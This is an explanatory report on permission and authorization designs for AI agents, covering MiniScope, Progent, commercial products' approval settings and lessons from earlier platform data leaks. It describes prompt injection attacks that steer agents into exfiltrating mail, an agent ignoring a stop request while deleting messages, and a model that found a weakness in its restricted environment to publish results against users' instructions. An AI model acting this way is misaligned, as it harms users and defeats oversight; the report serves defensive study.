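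The program predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly, but it wrongly granted 15.2 percent of the requests that people had refused. When it acted only on its most confident predictions, it was right 94.4 percent of the time, but these covered 25.9 percent of requests, and the user would still have to answer the rest.

People had allowed about 69 percent of the requests in the data, so a program that approved every request would have been right about 69 percent of the time. The researchers' program was right 66.9 percent of the time for a new user with no history, although it refused most of the requests that the person would have refused. Once it had the user's answers about one to four tasks, its accuracy rose to 77.7 percent. The test left out every decision where the person wanted the assistant to ask again, and those were probably the hardest to predict.

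Even a program that learned to predict users' choices perfectly would repeat their mistakes, including sharing too much data. When the assistant requested data it didn't need, participants shared it about 78 percent of the time if they believed it was necessary.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of permissions for a task

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to work out what access a task needs without relying on anyone's habits. The system sits between the agent and services such as Gmail, and keeps the user's real access tokens out of the agent's reach. The agent starts with no permissions. Before acting, it submits a list of the API calls it plans to make.

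MiniScope uses each service's documentation to find out which OAuth scopes allow which calls. It weights each scope by the number of different calls it allows, then chooses the set with the lowest total weight that allows every call in the plan. Picking the narrowest scope for each call wouldn't always give the lowest total. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 possible calls can be authorised in more than one way.

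For the email task, the agent first plans to search and read. MiniScope finds that read-only access is enough and asks the user to grant it once, for this session or permanently. When the agent then plans to reply, MiniScope asks for permission to send.

Zhu and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the agent to delete it after replying. Deleting needs much broader access, so the user sees a new request for full access to Gmail and can refuse. But sending the inbox to a stranger needs the same permission as sending a reply. If the user has allowed sending for the session, MiniScope lets the message through. The researchers acknowledge that their system doesn't protect against misuse within a granted scope.

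Even the deletion is stopped only if the user refuses, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. MiniScope's prompts are at least less frequent and easier to understand than a series of technical commands. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18 to 60 percent of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

MiniScope calculates which permissions to grant, which is more dependable than asking a language model to choose them. The best commercial models found the smallest set of permissions for 70 to 83 percent of tasks, and open models did so for 20 to 34 percent. MiniScope added only 1 to 6 percent to the time a task took.

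But "smallest" depends on how the system measures size. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether a task has only one best set. Counting calls also ignores how much harm each call can do, so a scope that allows one irreversible deletion counts as smaller than one that allows ten harmless searches. Developers can use a different measure, but then someone has to decide how much worse deleting is than reading.

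The calculation may be most useful before a product reaches its users. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector had permission for 50 kinds of API call when 32 would have been enough. The extra access would have let it change and delete email, though the product only offered to read it. OpenAI could correct that without requiring users' attention.

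### Progent: rules about the recipient

OAuth scopes are too coarse to tell an email to Dana from an email to a stranger. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, instead write rules about each tool and the values the agent gives it, such as an email's recipient. A language model drafts the rules, but ordinary code enforces them. In the revised version of their system, the email task would go roughly like this:

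1. A language model reads the user's request and writes the first rules. They allow the agent to search for Dana's emails about the meeting. The system blocks any call that no rule allows.

2. The search returns Dana's message and address. The language model proposes a new rule that lets the agent send email, but only to that address.

3. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, compares the two sets of rules. If the new set allows only calls that the old set already allowed, it takes effect automatically. Here it allows something new, so it needs approval.

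4. The stranger's text misleads the agent into trying to send the inbox to the stranger. The code compares the recipient with the rule, finds that they don't match and blocks the call.

5. The agent sends its reply to Dana, which the rule allows.

The stranger's text might also trick the language model that writes the rules into adding the stranger's address. But that would be another expansion, so it would need approval to take effect. This improves on an earlier version, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised because hostile text could lead it to loosen its own rules.

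Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks and prompt injection attacks. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 percent without a defence to 1.0 percent, and the agent still completed about as many of its ordinary tasks. On a second test, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The researchers got both results with a setting that approved every expansion automatically, so the protection didn't depend on a vigilant user.

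Progent's biggest advantage over MiniScope is that it needs few approvals, which matters given how people respond to approval prompts. Only 6 percent of rule changes were expansions that would have needed approval. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, but that person was probably paying more attention than a user who just wants to answer an email.

Real attackers can adapt to a defence, unlike a fixed set of test attacks. Progent can't stop misuse that stays within its rules. If Dana were the attacker, she could use her email to persuade the agent to include confidential information in its reply, because the rule restricts the reply's recipient and not its contents. It also doesn't cover agents that work by clicking on a screen, since a click has no recipient to check.

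Some limits are also hard to express as rules. Claude Code lets users write "deny" rules, which ordinary code enforces even when every other permission check is off. Many programmers instead write their security instructions as plain text for the model. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) gave an automated estimate that the product's built-in controls could enforce 16.6 percent of such instructions, and a check by human readers suggested that this was too high. The instruction "Never commit secrets", for instance, depends on what a file contains, which Claude Code's permission rules don't inspect.

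### What 21 proposals and five products lack

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents. It looked for low user effort, precise rules with a formal basis, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. It credited MiniScope and Progent with precise rules and consistent enforcement, but not with low user effort. Wu and colleagues' predictions require little effort but lack the other two qualities, since a prediction still needs another system to enforce it.

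Michael and Roesner concluded that none of the 21 systems fully achieved all three. But their lists put one system, FORGE, under every heading, so the gap may be slightly smaller than they suggest. They also found no proposal whose developers had proved that the code enforcing the rules was correct. That code is a small part of an agent, so proving it correct is a realistic place to start.

The survey gives less attention to wrong refusals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should report them, along with delays and the burden on users. A system that often refuses legitimate emails will drive people back to the mode that skips every check.

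In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial products: Claude's chatbot and its desktop agent Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and OpenAI's Codex. These mostly offered either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted users about every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. They found no permission settings in its agent mode, which operates a remote browser. Codex users could switch an automatic reviewer on or off, but only for all tools at once.

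The most troubling result came from a task much like the reply to Dana. The researchers set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", then asked it to write an email. Claude created the draft without asking for approval. A technical log showed that the app had marked the action as not requiring approval, and the same thing happened at least three times in June and July. A draft does far less harm than a sent email, but a user who chooses "Needs approval" reasonably expects the app to ask. The only stricter setting was to block the tool.

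The products were better than most of the research proposals at letting users change or revoke a permission later. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly allowed this. Cowork was an exception among the products, because an old session kept its access to a folder and could use it again whenever the user reopened it. The researchers found no way to end that access permanently except through the computer's own settings, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

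## How far the earlier cases apply to AI agents

Facebook, Android and the other platforms can serve as precedents in an argument for limiting AI agents early. The argument has four steps:

1. Platforms gave outside software wide access before they had safeguards, and this led to harm.

2. By the time the platforms tried to withdraw the access, developers and customers depended on it, so withdrawal was slow and partial.

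3. The access that people now give AI agents has the same features.

4. Companies should therefore limit that access before it spreads.

### Harm, dependence and delay

The first step fits every case in the comparison table, but these cases are notorious, so they can't show how likely harm is. They are better evidence that broad access makes harm larger when it occurs. Without friends' data, for instance, Kogan would have had only 270,000 profiles to sell.

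The second step is only partly right. Dependence helped slow the move to Manifest V3, but it didn't stop Twitter and Reddit from cutting off popular apps within months. It makes withdrawing access harder, but a company with a strong enough motive will still do it. Dependence also doesn't explain the most lasting damage, since outside companies could have copied people's data even if nobody had come to rely on their apps.

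### Where agents resemble the earlier software

When someone lets an agent read their mailbox, they also expose everyone who has written to them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher who didn't own the agent used an invented story about a project to ask it for a list of the emails it had received over 12 hours. It listed six, from different senders. When the researcher asked it to check, it listed all 18 conversations. The senders had no say in this, like Facebook users whose friends took a personality quiz. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) mentions a startup whose agent accidentally disclosed confidential information in 2025 about a possible company acquisition.

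Connectors often rely on the same long-lasting OAuth grants and coarse scopes as older apps. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites research which found that MCP servers also commonly reuse stored authorization for later tool calls, regardless of who makes them.

Tools also change after people approve them. Many connectors gained functions in the summer of 2026, but a tool's existing behaviour can change too. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent test requests to 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently, even though the researchers kept the version of each server's software fixed. A fixed version number therefore doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour, though the changes don't mean that anyone had tampered with the tools.

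### Where the comparison breaks down

Kogan's app only collected data, whereas an agent can also send messages, buy things and delete files. In most of the earlier cases, harm required a dishonest or careless developer, or a thief. With an agent, prompt injection can cause harm even if the developer and the user are both honest and careful.

An agent's needs are also harder to predict. Wu and colleagues point out that permission lists at installation depend on knowing a program's needs beforehand, but an agent works them out during the task. Asking the user about each need as it arises would interrupt them so often that the agent would lose much of its value.

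An agent may also be able to keep using a service through its website after the company closes its API. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail in its remote browser without the permission that its chat mode required.

The law may not stop AI agents from using a platform without its permission. In March 2026 Amazon won a court order that kept Perplexity's shopping agent out of Amazon accounts, but an appeals court overturned it on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, because only the user's browser contacts Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the browser and send back instructions. The judges also held that federal and Californian computer crime laws did not support the order. The court left its ruling in place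 in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon can still set conditions in its terms of service. The reasoning may not cover an agent whose browser runs on its maker's servers, as ChatGPT's does. But a mail company can no longer assume that closing its API to agents will keep them out.

Other differences make agents easier to control than the earlier software. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change the agent's behaviour for every user at once, without waiting for people to install an update or for thousands of developers to rewrite their apps. A bad change also reaches everyone at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. The company can't make such changes to OpenClaw, which runs on users' own machines, or to MCP servers that other companies operate.

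Users can also reverse some of an agent's actions. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers by how well someone could recover after using them. Of these, 333 only read data, and 203 change something. They put 115 of the 203 in the worst class, which includes any tool meant to deliver content to outsiders. The researchers drafted these labels with AI assistance, and the labels may be too optimistic. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 67 moved to a worse class and six to a better one.

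Waghmare and Sufi count a change as fully recoverable only if a complete copy of the earlier state exists, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A change to a private file can meet these conditions, but an email to a client can't. Restoring an old copy of a file may still erase what a colleague has written since.

### An agent with a whole mailbox

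Suppose Maria, an architect, connects an agent to her mailbox so it can arrange site visits. She grants it full access, which lets it read ten years of client emails, write to anyone in her name and permanently delete messages.

Telling an agent to be careful wouldn't be enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. The earlier cases suggest five rules that don't depend on the agent obeying instructions.

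The first is a narrow scope. If Maria let the agent read and send mail but not delete it, the mail server would block any attempt to empty her inbox. The agent could still read every client's email, because Gmail's scopes don't separate mail by subject. Maria would have to delete mail herself. Finer scopes would also mean more work for the mail company, which has to keep older apps running while it changes its API. Developers might benefit, though. When Li and colleagues tested their own system on 100 people, participants were 56 to 78 percent less likely to refuse its narrower requests than ordinary OAuth ones.

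If access expired after, say, 30 days, a thief who a year later stole the token of an agent that Maria had tried once and forgotten could not use it. But 30 days is enough time to copy a mailbox, and Maria would have to approve the same request every month for any agent she kept using, probably with less attention each time.

Asking Maria for consent again whenever a tool changes would let her refuse if her scheduling tool gained the ability to send files. But connectors change so often that asking about every change would wear her out. Asking only about new abilities to send, change or delete would tire her less.

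This rule would miss a tool whose behavior changes while its description stays the same. Chen and colleagues propose recording a tool's answers to test requests when it is first approved and comparing them with its later answers. That can catch some hidden changes, but not a tool that gives the right answer while secretly sending a copy of the data elsewhere.

Maria could use a log of what the agent took to work out which clients to warn. The log wouldn't prevent a theft or show where the mail went afterward, and it would contain private information about who wrote to her and when. Some agents lack even basic records. Pirch and colleagues found no system logging in three of the four agents they examined, and only partial logging in the fourth.

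The last rule forbids private exceptions. If the mail company barred agents from permanently deleting mail but secretly exempted a business partner, Maria would wrongly believe that her mail was safe. Publishing the exception would let her avoid that partner, though it wouldn't make the partner more careful. The company would also lose some freedom to make deals or test unreleased products.

Even with all five rules in force, a stranger could persuade the agent by email to send a client's drawings to an outside address. Maria has allowed the agent to send mail, her permission is recent, and no tool has changed. The log would record the theft, but only afterwards. Agents therefore need a rule that takes account of what they have already read, and the older cases offer no model for it.

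Using recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that required approval before an agent that had read data could contact any address not on an approved list. The rule would have paused the agent in all 29 attacks that the researchers could link to a particular action, though the user would still have had to refuse approval. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or writes, would have paused it in 18. The other eleven pauses depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. Across 1,209 harmless sessions, the stricter rule added only nine approval requests to the 1,895 that the simpler one produced.

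Maria probably shouldn't have to write these rules herself. Yan ran a trial with 113 people who had no professional software background, in which an agent did several things they hadn't asked for. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's unwanted behaviour than people who approved each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. In this group, 148 unwanted actions went ahead, and people had approved 133 of them when asked. Safe defaults from the mail company or the agent's maker would protect more people than a page of settings.

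### The case for opening early

The best argument against early limits is that nobody can design good safeguards without seeing how people use a product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the 2025 release of ChatGPT agent this way, saying it was important "to begin learning from contact with reality". He also advised users to give the agent only the access it needed. OpenAI had withheld an early language model, GPT-2, over fears of misuse. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company later came to believe that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

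The judges in the Amazon case also thought that a ban on Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides good evidence for learning from use. It describes a model that the company was using internally for very long tasks. Users told the model to post the results of one experiment only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such barriers, and OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor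 that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

But this is an argument for small trials that a company can watch and stop, because learning from use helps only if the company is able and willing to act quickly on what it learns. OpenAI's model had a limited group of users, all inside the company. Facebook's managers also learned from use, but took nearly two years to shut off friends' data.

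Some lessons also come too late. OpenAI quickly closed the model's public submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. That did little harm, but Maria's clients, who never agreed to take part in the experiment, could not take back their letters so easily. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* objected that if private data leaks, the user is responsible, not OpenAI.

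There is less time to set limits "before access spreads" than the fourth step assumes. The official MCP registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966 in the 89 days to late July 2026 (Bharti, 2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*). A listed server may have hardly any users, so these numbers don't measure how much people depend on agents, but the spread has clearly begun. Companies can still limit each new ability before they release it, and the case for this is strongest for sending, publishing and permanent deletion, where a mistake may be impossible to reverse. For actions that users can easily undo, companies will probably learn more from a short trial with a log and an end date than from a rule based on guesswork.

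### What specialists think is missing

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should work on. Permission frameworks for AI agents came third in importance, after a national strategy to deter attacks on AI and better sharing of incident information. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security or agent monitoring, a conflict of interest they disclose.

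Their proposals suggest that much basic work remains. They want someone to establish which parts of OAuth and similar systems are good enough for agents, and to catalogue how permissions fail in practice. They also call for shared audit record formats, so that investigators can follow an agent across organisations. Under their proposals, each agent would have a temporary identity with permissions for a single task, rather than all of its user's permissions. Maria's agent, for example, would lose its access once it had arranged the site visit.

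Gekker and colleagues also warn against relying on one AI agent to check another, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. This is a fair concern about the classifiers that now approve agents' actions. But one alternative Gekker and colleagues prefer is human review, and in Anthropic's study people missed far more dangerous commands than the classifier did. Their other alternatives, formal verification and limits built into hardware, don't depend on a reviewer staying attentive.

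Another proposal would let an agent act before getting permission and undo its work if a person later refused. This would spare users from waiting at every step, but few systems could support it yet. Of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 included a way to roll back changes, and even fewer could reverse an effect outside the agent, such as a payment.
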